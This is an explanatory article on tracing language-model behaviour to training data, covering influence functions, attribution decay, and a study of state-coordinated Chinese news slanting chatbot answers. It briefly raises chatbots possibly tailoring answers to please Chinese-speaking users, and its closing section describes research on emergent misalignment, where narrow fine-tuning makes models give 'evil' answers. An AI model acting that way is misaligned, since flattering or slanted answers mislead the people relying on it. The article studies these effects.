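They also ask researchers to report an effect's direction, size and rank separately, because a good rank correlation can hide scores with the wrong sign, or effects too small for their order to matter.

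### Which audits can use the scores?

The evidence supports using these scores to search for passages worth reading. A list in which a quarter or half of the entries state the relevant fact or pattern saves an auditor a great deal of work compared with a random sample. False leads take time, but the auditor can inspect them. Auditors can improve the search by writing a slanted and a neutral version of the answer, then ranking documents by the difference between their influence on each. In the tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, this subtraction was essential for reflexives and for words like "anymore", but made little difference for facts and the other two patterns.

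Comparing large groups of documents is also more promising than comparing single ones, because some chance errors cancel out. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) measured this for models that make predictions from tables of data. Across training seeds and saved checkpoints, influence rankings had a stability of 0.85 for individual training tasks and 0.91 for the processes that generated them. The gain is modest, and a stable ranking can still be wrong. In that study, two methods could each give consistent results but identify different data as important.

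Adding up scores does not cancel out errors that are all in the same direction. If short texts get inflated scores, a news agency whose files contain thousands of datelines like "Buenos Aires, October 23." could appear more influential than a magazine that published long reports on the same events. An auditor comparing sources should check whether the result holds across different methods, training runs and text lengths. Even if it does, the auditor should retrain a smaller model with and without one of the sources before telling a developer to change the training mixture.

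The scores are too weak to support decisions about a particular document, such as paying one author and not another, blaming an article for a false answer, or concluding that a page had no effect because it ranked low. Sindlinger and colleagues themselves warn of unfair payment and unwarranted blame. STRIDE's low correlations with retraining are another reason for caution. To show that a document changed an answer, researchers need to train models with and without it, enough times to separate its effect from chance. For a single page in a large corpus, that may be too expensive.

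## When no single document matters, what should be traced?

Even a perfect test of one document can find no effect when another document states the same fact. An auditor can test a group instead, such as everything by one author or from one website. Most attribution methods score a group by adding up its members' scores, which can misstate the group's combined effect.

### Why effects do not add up

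In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked for the set of training examples whose removal would change a prediction the most. They worked mainly with linear regression (fitting a line to data points), where a formula gives the exact effect of removing any set of points.

Suppose the data contain c identical copies of a point. Each copy has a leverage h, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the point pulls the line towards itself. Removing all the copies changes the prediction by

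c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times as much as removing one. With four copies and a leverage of 0.2, that is 16 times as much, not 4. The remaining copies help hold the line in place, so each removal moves it further than the last.

Effects can also cancel. Removing point A may raise a prediction, and so may removing point B, yet removing both may raise it less than removing A alone. This happens when removing A moves the line so that B pulls the prediction up instead of down.

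A partial remedy is to remove the most influential example, refit the model, score everything again and repeat. Hu and colleagues found that this worked better than scoring once on three datasets, including one of handwritten digits. But the method can't correct a bad first choice. Two documents that state the same fact would both start with a score of zero, so any document with a slight effect would rank above them.

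*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* instead adds a correction for every pair of examples, based on whether they push the model in similar directions. On six small models, this raised the rank correlation with retraining by up to 0.67. The researchers also compared ways of picking 13,534 examples from about 270,000 to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B. The model's average score on seven tests was 57.3 with the examples that had the highest individual influence scores, 63.0 with random examples and 66.9 with the corrected method. The examples with the highest influence scores tend to resemble each other, so the model learns much the same thing from each. A list of top documents may likewise show an auditor many versions of one influence and omit others.

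A group's total score can also hide differences among its documents. If half of a newspaper's articles score +2 for a slanted answer and the other half score −2, the total is zero, the same as for a newspaper with no influence. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) proposes also measuring the spread, using half the variance of the scores, which is 2 for the first newspaper and 0 for the second. In the paper's tests on small classifiers, summed scores tended to be less accurate for groups with a wider spread.

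### Attribution decay

Redundancy may become more common as datasets grow. Dai and Gifford studied this in image generators in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (2026). They described an early version of the work in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024). Their diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears.

The two MIT researchers took a generated image, removed one unit of training data and generated the image again from the same noise. A unit could be a single picture, all pictures of one person, or all works by one artist. They repeated this for every unit and recorded the largest change, which they call the counterfactual radius. A small radius means no single unit made much difference.

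To avoid retraining a model for every unit, they built an ensemble, a set of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Each component sees a different slice of the data. Six artists, for example, need only four components:

| Artist | Components trained on the artist's work |
|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 |
| B | 1 and 3 |
| C | 1 and 4 |
| D | 2 and 3 |
| E | 2 and 4 |
| F | 3 and 4 |

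Switching off components 1 and 2 removes artist A. Components 3 and 4 were never trained on A's work, but together they were trained on every other artist's. This works because every artist has the same number of components and no two artists have the same set. Twenty components, with ten for each artist, could cover 184,756 artists.

In MIT's *When AI art has no author*, Gifford calls this the first exact method for efficient deletion on a large scale. Exact here means that nothing learned from A remains. But switching off component 1 also discards some of what the ensemble learned from B and C, so the change in the image is not due to A alone. Dai and Gifford therefore repeated the test on a small scale by retraining 1,282 ordinary models, and found the same trend.

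Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections. The average radius shrank roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the dataset cut it by about the same percentage. The fit explained 85 per cent of the variation when they compared pixels, and 59 per cent when they used a measure of what the images depict. They call the trend attribution decay.

In a test on handwritten digits, the radius fell as the dataset grew from 256 to 8,192 images, even though the removed data always made up the same share. The researchers kept the share constant by dividing the dataset into 96 parts and removing one part at a time. So the fact that a single picture makes up a smaller share of a larger dataset doesn't fully explain the fall. In another test, with digits made only of black and white pixels, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same whichever unit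 was removed.

Resemblance also became a worse guide to influence. One ensemble, trained on 50,000 artworks, produced an image that most resembled a landscape by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work from the training data left the image largely unchanged. The evidence about artists is more limited than the rest because it comes from just two ensembles. They were trained on different art collections, so the contents of the collections may explain part of the difference between the ensembles.

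### Does the same happen in language models?

All of these results come from image models. Dai and Gifford attribute the decay to repetition in the data rather than to the type of model, so they suspect that language models behave similarly, but their experiments do not test this.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, varied how many documents taught each fact, and measured what share of those documents an attribution method ranked at the top. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share fell from about 90 per cent to below 10 per cent for TRAK, the method from Park and colleagues' paper of that name, and from 70 to 45 per cent for EK-FAC.

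This is a test of the methods, since nobody removed a document to see whether the answer changed. Part of the failure was also technical, because the usual training loss gives very little gradient to a word that the model already predicts with confidence. If the model gives the right word a probability p, the gradient is 1 − p times what it would be with a loss based on the odds, p/(1 − p), so at a probability of 0.99 it is 1 per cent as large. The researchers switched to that loss and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, the share of documents that plain gradient similarity found rose from 1 to 100 per cent. It may therefore be possible to identify all the documents that teach a fact even if the model could do without any one of them.

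The effects of removing training data are much easier to predict for a model trained on very little data than for one trained on billions of documents. *Small edits, large models* (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 236 documents, about half of them Wikipedia edits linked to advocacy. In each of ten runs, the MAGIC method perfectly ranked the effects of leaving out five different subsets.

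### Removable but still responsible

Dai draws the strong conclusion from attribution decay that if removing a piece of data barely changes an image, the data "didn't have any influence on the final output" (quoted in Yavuz, 2026, *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*).

A document can contribute to a model's answer even if removing it alone leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose a motion passes by 60 votes to 40. It would still have passed without any one of the 60 supporters, but it passed because of them. Removing one voter at a time can't distinguish a supporter from someone who didn't vote. Philosophers call this situation overdetermination, and it is common when many causes have the same effect. Removing documents one at a time can show that no single document was necessary, but finding out whether a document belonged to a group that mattered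 requires removing the group.

Dai and Gifford are more careful on this point. They note that an image can always be attributed to the training set as a whole, and that their findings don't rule out attribution to groups. They also mention an exception for single images, which is that large commercial models reproduce a training picture almost exactly at a rate of around one in a million.

Yavuz asked Dai whether a model could still produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if its training data contained none of Hockney's work. Dai called such scenarios speculative but said the model could if the data still held traces of the painting, such as parodies. But those parodies exist only because Hockney made the painting. Deleting an artist's files from a dataset therefore removes much less than would be missing if the artist had never worked.

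The distinction matters for payment. If artists were paid according to the effect of removing their work, a company could owe each of them less by training on more artists. Dai notes the irony that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is." Shapley values would instead divide the group's effect among its members, and a flat fee would ignore individual effects. Measurements can inform the choice of payment method, but they aren't enough to determine what is fair. Dai and Gifford also suggest that companies might use unattributability to deny that a model had access to a work, since access is one element of proving copyright infringement. That defence looks weak if the company's records list the work among the training data.

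Because of attribution decay, failing to find a single document that biased an answer is no evidence that the training data are balanced. In the earlier example of the dam, deleting all 400 of the ministry's articles might change the answer a great deal, even though deleting any one of them would probably change nothing. If 200 local newspapers had reprinted the ministry's press releases, even removing the ministry's whole website might have no effect. An auditor would need to group the articles by where the text originated rather than where it appeared.

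### Smaller than a document

Sometimes a whole document is too large a unit to trace. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried to find the text that makes small language models toxic. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text, used EK-FAC to score each document's influence on toxic replies, removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained. Removing the top 10 per cent reduced toxicity by no more than 10 per cent. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33 per cent but also made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

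A single score per document mixes a few insults with thousands of harmless words. High scores also came from common words and punctuation that appear in every kind of text. IF-Guide, the team's alternative, works with tokens:

1. Average the gradients of many toxic replies and subtract the average gradient of harmless ones.
2. Use the result to score every token in the corpus, and mark the top 1 per cent.
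3. Starting with the documents that have the most and strongest marked tokens, select those tokens and one neighbour on each side, until the selection reaches 2 per cent of the corpus.
4. Train a new model that is rewarded for predicting the rest of the text and penalized for predicting the selected tokens.

The team tested four models with up to about a billion parameters, generating 25 replies to each prompt. The share of prompts with at least one toxic reply fell by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4, and the average score of the most toxic reply fell by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5. Subtler toxicity, such as stereotyping, fell by a factor of 2.1 to 2.8.

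These figures overstate how much of the toxicity came from the selected tokens, because the penalty does more than remove them. The results for a 410-million-parameter model separate the two effects:

| Training method | Prompts with at least one toxic reply |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58% |
| Replacing documents flagged by a toxicity classifier | 33% |
| Ignoring the selected tokens | 26% |
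| Penalizing the selected tokens | 9% |

Ignoring the tokens is the closest match to deleting data, and it cut toxicity by about half. The penalty goes further by teaching the model to avoid such words. Even the result from ignoring tokens doesn't cleanly compare tokens with documents, because the document test used a smaller model and did not subtract the gradients of harmless replies. Tracing tokens instead of documents probably helped, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

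IF-Guide is also sensitive to its settings. With no neighbouring tokens included, 43 per cent of prompts still produced a toxic reply, and with two on each side, 45 per cent did. Fluency fell most for Llama-3.2-1B, whose perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 29 per cent. Matlin and colleagues add that the IF-Guide team reused its token selections only within the same body of text. It is still unknown whether the findings would carry over to a new corpus, or whether IF-Guide would beat a token classifier that needs little computation, once the computation for the influence scores is counted.

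This approach suits insults because the harm lies in a few words. Deleting words would not correct the slant in the dam example, which comes from what the articles leave out.

### Choosing the unit

Matlin and colleagues recommend tracing the same unit that a developer could change. Each unit answers a different question:

| Unit | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Which words in a document carry the effect? | A slant spread across a whole text |
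| Document | Would the answer change without this page? | The same claim on other pages |
| Author | Does the answer depend on this person's work? | Quotations and imitations by others |
| Website | Would dropping or adding this publisher change the answer? | Reprints elsewhere, and articles with opposing effects |
| Language | Do answers in one language depend on text in another? | Differences between outlets that share a language |
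| Topic | Would more or less text on this subject change the answer? | Which side the text takes |
| Stage of training | Did the slant appear in pretraining or post-training? | Which documents in that stage caused it |

An article about the dam has an author, a website, a language and a topic, so its influence counts towards all four. An auditor can compare websites with each other, but adding a website's effect to a topic's would count any article that belongs to both twice.

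It makes sense to trace a slant to a stage of training first, because a developer with saved copies of the model can compare answers before and after each stage without retraining. The next step is to remove large groups of documents and retrain a small model. For image generators, *GUDA* estimates the effect of removing a group, such as images in one artistic style, by briefly training the finished model further instead of retraining it from scratch.

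If removing a group of documents changes the answer, the auditor can split the group and test the parts. Suppose removing all 400 of the ministry's articles changes the answer, but removing any one batch of 40 does not. The batches probably repeat each other, so the right source to name is the ministry's coverage as a whole. If removing the whole group changes nothing, testing a few parts separately is still worthwhile, because their effects may have cancelled out.

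## How does state-controlled news affect chatbot answers?

When a government supplies many newspapers with the same text, an auditor can trace the many copies as a group. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced such text from Chinese newspapers into a training corpus, then looked for signs of it in the answers of commercial chatbots. The paper, published in *Nature* in May 2026, contains six studies. Five are about China, and the last compares 37 other countries.

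### From newspapers to the training corpus

The Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party promotes and restricts news coverage, and sometimes has newspapers print articles that the government wrote. Earlier research had identified 530,694 such articles from 2012 to 2022. Waight and colleagues added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping, and carries approved news. They call the whole collection "state-coordinated media", avoiding the word "propaganda" because people also use it to attack media they oppose.

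For the first study, the team searched for this text in CulturaX, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl that contains about 189 million Chinese documents. The team compared the five-word sequences in each document with those in the state-coordinated articles and counted a match when the cosine similarity was at least 0.2. For example, an article and a web page with 400 distinct sequences each match if they share at least 80. If the page has 1,600 sequences because it also carries advertisements and other stories, they must share at least 160. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the cut-off. One judged that 86 per cent of them showed copying, either from one another or from a common source, and the other judged that 95 per cent did.

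About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. That is about 12 times the share that matched a similar number of Chinese Wikipedia articles in the same test. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword, while documents about football or the weather were close to the overall rate. A model trained on this corpus therefore gets much more than 1.64 per cent of its material on Chinese politics from state-coordinated text.

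Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, although the team's list of such sites was incomplete. The ten sites with the most matches included a fiction-reading site and the websites of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer. Most matching documents shared only some passages with an official article. The team thinks more of the matches come from the spread of standard official wording across the Chinese internet than from direct copying of scripted articles.

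### Phrases that the models could finish

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the team tested whether the companies' models had memorised official wording. It selected the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of state-coordinated media and the 1,000 most typical of the rest of CulturaX. It gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared the model's continuation with the real ending. A phrase counted as memorised if changing fewer than 40 per cent of the characters would turn the continuation into the real ending.

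The team tested GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the official phrases, a share at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. With a stricter limit of 20 per cent of characters, the rates for official phrases fell by about half.

The team tested whether the official phrases were simply easier to guess by counting the different endings that followed each opening in a sample of 9.5 million CulturaX documents. Of the ordinary openings, 44 per cent had only one ending, compared with 6 per cent of the official ones, so the ordinary phrases should have been easier to complete. Several of the published examples are website disclaimers, such as the notice that an article represents only its author's views.

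The test gives good evidence that this wording was in the models' training data, but it doesn't show which sources the wording came from. A slogan could have come from a newspaper, a party document or a blog that repeated it. The rates are also a poor measure of how much state-coordinated text the training data contained, because the team deliberately chose phrases that appear often.

### Adding scripted news to a model

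To see whether such text changes answers, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with published parameters that had seen very little Chinese. One version trained on scripted news. Two others trained on comparison texts:

| Comparison text | Matched to the scripted news by | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| General Chinese web text, with state-coordinated matches removed | Length | Any extra Chinese text has the same effect |
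| Unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers | Length, year and broad topic | Any Chinese newspaper coverage of similar subjects has the same effect |

The team trained each version on up to 64,000 examples of no more than 512 tokens. To save computation, it trained small add-on matrices in each layer instead of changing all 13 billion parameters. It then trained every version on the same 6,706 instructions, mostly in English, so that the models could answer questions. Each version answered 144 Chinese-language questions about China, and GPT-4o compared the answers with those of a base model trained only on the instructions.

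After extra pretraining on only 6,400 scripted examples, the model gave the more favourable answer nearly 80 per cent of the time, compared with about half if the pretraining had no effect. All three kinds of text made answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the largest effect. Answers also changed in other languages, mainly those that share written characters with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese. Answers in English changed less. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions.

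When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the base model and the version trained on general web text both answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described the system as a hybrid. The version trained on scripted news also answered no, and described China as a democratic country. The pattern was less clear when the question was whether local elections were fair. The version trained on unscripted news noted that candidates needed government approval, while the version trained on general web text answered that the elections were fair and that China had a multi-party system. Single answers like these are much weaker evidence than the comparison across all 144 questions.

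The comparison groups don't rule out every difference in subject. The topics used for matching were as broad as "local politics", so the scripted articles may still have said more about national leaders. The unscripted articles also came from state-controlled newspapers, so the difference between scripted and unscripted news measures only what scripting adds, which is probably less than the full effect of state control.

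### The same question in Chinese and English

Because the extra training had its strongest effect in Chinese, Waight and colleagues predicted that commercial models would also be more favourable to the Chinese government when answering in Chinese. In the fourth study, they asked GPT-3.5 the same questions, such as whether Xi Jinping is an autocrat, in Chinese and English. They translated each answer into the other language so raters could compare the two answers in one language without knowing which was the translation. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese then chose the answer that reflected more positively on the subject.

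On 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3 per cent of the time on average. On 191 control questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. If GPT-3.5 were generally more positive in Chinese, or if translation made Chinese answers sound warmer, the control questions should have shown a similar gap.

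The 52.8 per cent figure is an average, and the Chinese answer did better on some control questions and the English one on others. A larger test with 828 questions about six countries found a likely reason. In Chinese, several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but not clearly more or less favourable to English-speaking countries. This time language models judged the answers. For questions about China, they rated the Chinese answer more favourable 69 per cent of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 73 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude 3 Opus.

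Because researchers' questions may not resemble what people actually ask, the team used real prompts for the fifth study. They took 822 that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. A referee objected that WildChat's users had volunteered their conversations and might not be typical, so the team added 130 questions from the Chinese question-and-answer sites Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu. All four models again answered more favourably in Chinese.

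The team also read a sample of WildChat conversations and found 98 about Chinese politics. In nearly half of these, users asked ChatGPT to write something, often for school or work, and in about 30 per cent they asked for information or an opinion. Any slant in the answers could therefore end up in essays and reports under the users' names.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media explains the Chinese results, similar gaps should appear in other countries with little press freedom. The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its national language. This restriction matters because a government has less control over text in a language that many people use elsewhere. The team asked four models about 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index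 from Reporters Without Borders.

When a country had less press freedom, models tended to be more favourable in its national language than in English. For countries with the most press freedom, the Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the GPT models were sometimes less favourable in the national language. Waight and colleagues suggest that competition among free media may encourage negative news.

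Press freedom goes together with many other things, including wealth and the amount of text online, so the pattern alone doesn't identify a cause. Several checks narrow the possibilities:

- **Other subjects.** When the team asked about the United States and China instead of the speakers' own country, the relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared. General positivity in some languages is therefore an unlikely explanation.
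- **Other comparison languages.** The pattern remained when Spanish or Chinese replaced English, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese.
- **Other measures of media freedom.** Five indicators from V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy, gave similar results. The weakest relationship was with a government's technical ability to censor the internet, which some countries with limited press freedom lack.

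Differences were much smaller for questions about individual leaders than for questions about countries or institutions. The team attributes this to Claude models' tendency to avoid judging politicians. The list of leaders may also have contributed, because it included opposition figures, and pro-government text would be unlikely to make answers about them more favourable.

### The 2026 models

The models in these audits are old. Messing, a co-author of the paper, describes a replication with newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All of them still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the extra favourability in the national language tended to be greater where the press was less free. The correlation was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

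This correlation is very strong, but it applies to averages over more than a hundred questions per country, which smooth out much of the variation between answers. It doesn't mean that press freedom predicts a single answer well. The replication also leaves out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, which the original study kept, according to *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the team's website. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 per cent, so the results for different models rest on different sets of questions. The page also adds China to the 37 original countries, using data from the Chinese–English audit.

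Messing reports that newer models complete official phrases far more often than older ones did. The site's *Memorization Evidence* page shows that the newer models received different instructions and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, which makes this comparison less certain. Comparing official and ordinary phrases within one model avoids this problem, and the newer models still complete official phrases at least as often as ordinary ones.

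*Cross-Model Audit* also describes how the replication ranked nine models, each in Chinese and English, based on which of two answers a judge found more favourable to China. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, ranked as the most favourable in both languages. Messing found official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy" in its English answers. Comparing a model's Chinese and English answers would understate a slant like this one, because both lean the same way.

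Fortune (2026) contrasts the *Nature* findings with Anthropic's score of 94 per cent on its own test of political even-handedness. A model can score high overall and still be slanted on some subjects in some languages, so a test of neutrality has to compare answers across languages as well as within one.

### Other explanations for the difference

Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China without any government script. The retraining experiment suggests that this explains part of the difference, since even general web text made Llama 2 more favourable. The team had removed recognisable state-coordinated text from that sample, but paraphrases of official views probably remained, and censorship would have kept some criticism off the web. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the state's influence from that of ordinary writers.

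Post-training could also contribute. Developers may do less of it in Chinese than in English, or the models may have learned to give answers that they predict Chinese-speaking users will like. The Llama 2 experiment gives some evidence that post-training matters, because the effect of scripted news shrank when the team translated the instructions into Chinese. Nobody outside the companies can check how much post-training contributes in GPT or Claude.

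The English answers aren't a neutral standard. If English-language media are too critical of China, an answer in Chinese could be both more favourable and more accurate. Replacing English with Spanish in the 37-country study reduces this concern, but the audits measure only which answer is more favourable, not whether either is accurate.

Using language models as judges raises another problem. GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude 3 Opus judged the Claude models, so a judge could share the slant it was supposed to detect. The team compared a sample of judgements with those of three research assistants and found that correcting for the judge's errors barely changed the results. The results were also similar when GPT-4o replaced Claude 3 Opus as judge. The replication mostly used a panel of six models from different companies, as *Model Audit* describes. These checks make it unlikely that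 the judges created the overall pattern.

The judgements don't show how large the slant is. A model would score 100 per cent if its Chinese answers were always very slightly more favourable to the government, but 50 per cent if they were much more favourable half the time and slightly less favourable the other half. For the retraining experiment, the team also had GPT-4o rate each answer separately. Scripted news again increased the share of favourable answers more than the other texts did.

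### How far Llama 2 is from a commercial model

One referee argued that the retraining results were unsurprising and unrepresentative, because the team had trained a fairly small model on little except state news. Commercial models learn from a huge mixture of text that includes neutral and critical articles as well as official ones. The team replied that official text makes up a large share of CulturaX's text on sensitive subjects. It also pointed out that the news was not the last text the model was trained on, because instruction training came afterward.

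The objection still limits what the experiment can show. Even for the political keyword with the highest match rate, about three-quarters of the CulturaX documents did not match state-coordinated media, whereas every document added to one version of Llama 2's training was a scripted article. Waight and colleagues also acknowledge that text used late in training probably has more influence than earlier text. They present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training. Mixing scripted articles into ordinary Chinese text at the rate found in CulturaX would have been a closer test.

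The same referee thought it obvious that a model would reflect slanted training data. The authors replied that this was less certain than it seemed, because models share much of their internal machinery across languages and post-training could have cancelled the effect. They said their contribution was to measure how large the influence is. For commercial models, however, they measured the difference between languages and did not estimate how much of that difference comes from state-coordinated text.

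A smaller study of childhood vaccine schedules supports the idea that official text in a language affects chatbots' answers in that language. The team asked three models, in each country's main language, when children should receive particular doses. The models usually gave the American schedule. Where a country's official timing differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the local timing about 8 per cent of the time when 60 per cent of the language's speakers lived in that country, and about 17 per cent of the time when 98 per cent did. Health ministries can affect answers in this way without controlling the press or trying to influence chatbots.

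### A case built without influence scores

Waight and colleagues separately studied the corpus, the commercial models and a model they could retrain. They did not use an influence function or any other attribution score, and outsiders can't compute one for GPT-4o or Claude.

The six studies make a stronger case together because they have different weaknesses. Evidence of memorisation can't show that official text affects the opinions a model expresses, but the retraining experiment can, at least for Llama. That experiment can't show what happens in a commercial model, but it led to a prediction about Chinese and English answers that the audits confirmed. Another cause, such as weaker post-training in Chinese, could explain the audit results but not why scripted news changed Llama 2 more than unscripted news did. The researchers acknowledge that each study has other possible explanations,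 but argue that state control of the media best explains all six.

That conclusion is reasonable if it means that state-coordinated text contributes to the slant in commercial models. There is direct evidence that a public corpus contains such text and that the text affects Llama, but its effect on GPT and Claude is inferred. Nobody has compared either model with a version trained without state-coordinated text, and the studies can't identify which articles mattered. Retraining a small model without the matching documents would help, although paraphrases of the official text would remain.

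### How a model hides the source

Waight and colleagues call this process laundering, because a model can make a government's message look like objective information. The source can be hard to recognise even before a chatbot blends it with others, for instance when a commercial newspaper prints a scripted article or official text appears on a machinery manufacturer's website.

Much of this happens before training begins, which makes filtering difficult. A developer who removed every known Chinese government and news site from CulturaX would lose many useful pages but keep about 88 per cent of the matching documents. Searching for shared wording would catch more of them, but it would miss paraphrases and could remove independent articles that quote officials to criticise them.

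A company could also remove the difference between languages by translating every question into English before answering it. Waight and colleagues warn that this would remove a visible symptom without solving the underlying problem. Outsiders would also no longer be able to detect the slant by comparing answers across languages.

The researchers found no sign that governments had written this text for language models, and they believe the influence so far is unintentional. They worry that governments will now have a reason to try to influence models on purpose. State outlets already have an advantage because they often publish for free, while many independent newspapers charge readers and restrict the use of their articles for training.

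State media has the same advantage when a chatbot searches the web. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) reports that chatbots often direct users to state media because much of the prominent Western press is behind paywalls, and most major news sites block AI companies' crawlers. A chatbot that searches the web at least shows a link, so a reader can see that the source is a state outlet.

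## Can a slant or trait be traced to its source?

Waight and colleagues could find official Chinese news in a corpus because it repeats set phrases, but many slants have no fixed wording. A model that habitually sides with the authorities may do so in answers about dams, vaccines and school closures that share almost no phrases. An influence score is calculated from one such answer, whose gradient reflects its subject and vocabulary as well as its attitude. As Sindlinger and colleagues point out, a document may score highly because it shares a different feature with the query that merely tends to occur alongside the trait.

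In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on a mixture of ordinary and malicious opinions, then asked it about getting revenge. The model recommended violence and, in passing, mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. When the team grouped the influential training examples by theme, ordinary influence scores ranked legal terms, tax relief and food highly, which fit the passing remarks better than the malicious advice.

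### Subtracting a matched answer

One remedy is the subtraction that Sindlinger and colleagues used, this time between a slanted answer and an even-handed answer to the same question. Suppose a model has two parameters, one that matters for the subject of dams and one for siding with officials. The slanted answer has the gradient (5, 1) and the even-handed answer (5, −1). With curvature left out, the scores are:

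| Document | Gradient | Slanted answer | Even-handed answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering report on the dam | (2, 0) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Editorial backing officials over a school closure | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The engineering report ranks first by the ordinary score because it is about dams, but the editorial ranks first by the difference, even though it never mentions a dam.

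Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, developed this idea to find the causes of factual errors. They planted mistakes in a collection of news articles with summaries. In about half the summaries that mentioned England, for instance, they changed the name to China. They did the same with three other pairs of places, altering between 0.4 and 1.2 per cent of the data for each pair. A model trained on this data made the same mistakes in new summaries. For each pair, the team took five of these summaries, corrected the place name, and looked for the training examples responsible for the mistake.

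The method trains two copies of an early checkpoint of the model for a few more steps, one on the corrected summaries and one on the faulty ones. A training example is suspect if the copy trained on corrected summaries predicts it worse than the other copy does. A small classifier then learns to tell the 500 most suspect examples from the 500 least suspect and rates the whole dataset. This procedure avoids computing a gradient for every training example.

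This method scored 93 on a scale where 100 means every planted mistake ranked above everything else. BM25 scored 13, the gradient method TracIn 3, and a random order just under 1. The subtraction mattered most. In the test where Belfast replaced London, removing the subtraction lowered the score from 96 to 18, while removing the classifier lowered it to 86.

The method also worked on mistakes that nobody had planted. A model trained on New York Times summaries named people absent from the article 18 per cent of the time. Starting from 20 corrected examples, Ladhak and colleagues removed the 50,000 training examples that the method ranked as most suspicious and retrained the model, which lowered the rate to 5 per cent. Removing the 50,000 examples that TracIn ranked highest left the rate at 18 per cent. The summaries matched the reference versions slightly less well after so much deletion.

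If an answer names the wrong country, the correction is obvious and changes a single word. Social and political slants, which Ladhak and colleagues did not test, are harder to correct. Someone has to write the even-handed answer about the dam, and the scores will depend on what that person thinks it should include. If the new answer is also longer or more formal, the scores will partly reflect those differences too.

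### Scoring against the trait itself

Kowal and colleagues avoid the need for a matched answer by changing what the influence function measures. In the activations a of one of the model's layers, researchers can often find a direction v that corresponds to a trait, for example by training a simple classifier to separate text that shows the trait from text that doesn't. The dot product v · a then measures how strongly the trait is present. Concept Influence, as they call their method, puts the gradient of this measure, g_v, where the gradient of the query's loss used to be:

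influence of z on the trait = −g_v · H⁻¹g_z

With the minus sign, a positive score means that giving document z more weight strengthens the trait. The calculation still runs on a particular prompt, but it now targets the trait rather than the exact words of the response. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) had earlier combined this kind of classifier with the attribution method TRAK to trace concepts inside image classifiers.

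Kowal and colleagues tested their version, Concept Influence, on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave much more widely. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed. The flawed halves contained malicious opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school maths problems. Another language model rated the fine-tuned models' answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. On all four datasets, removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest and retraining worked better than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions.

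They also tried two shortcuts:

- **Vector Filter** scores a document by v · a alone, which is how strongly the document itself displays the trait. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time needed to prepare the inverse Hessian.
- **Projection Difference** subtracts the same measurement for the answer the model would have given anyway, so it reflects what training on the example would change. It took 142 seconds.

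Vector Filter did well on a real collection of chatbot conversations. Fine-tuning on all of them raised a model's evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 and its score for following instructions from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5 per cent that Vector Filter rated safest produced the same instruction score but an evil score of 0.8. The full method did about as well as ordinary influence functions on this data. All of these evil scores are very low on a scale of 100.

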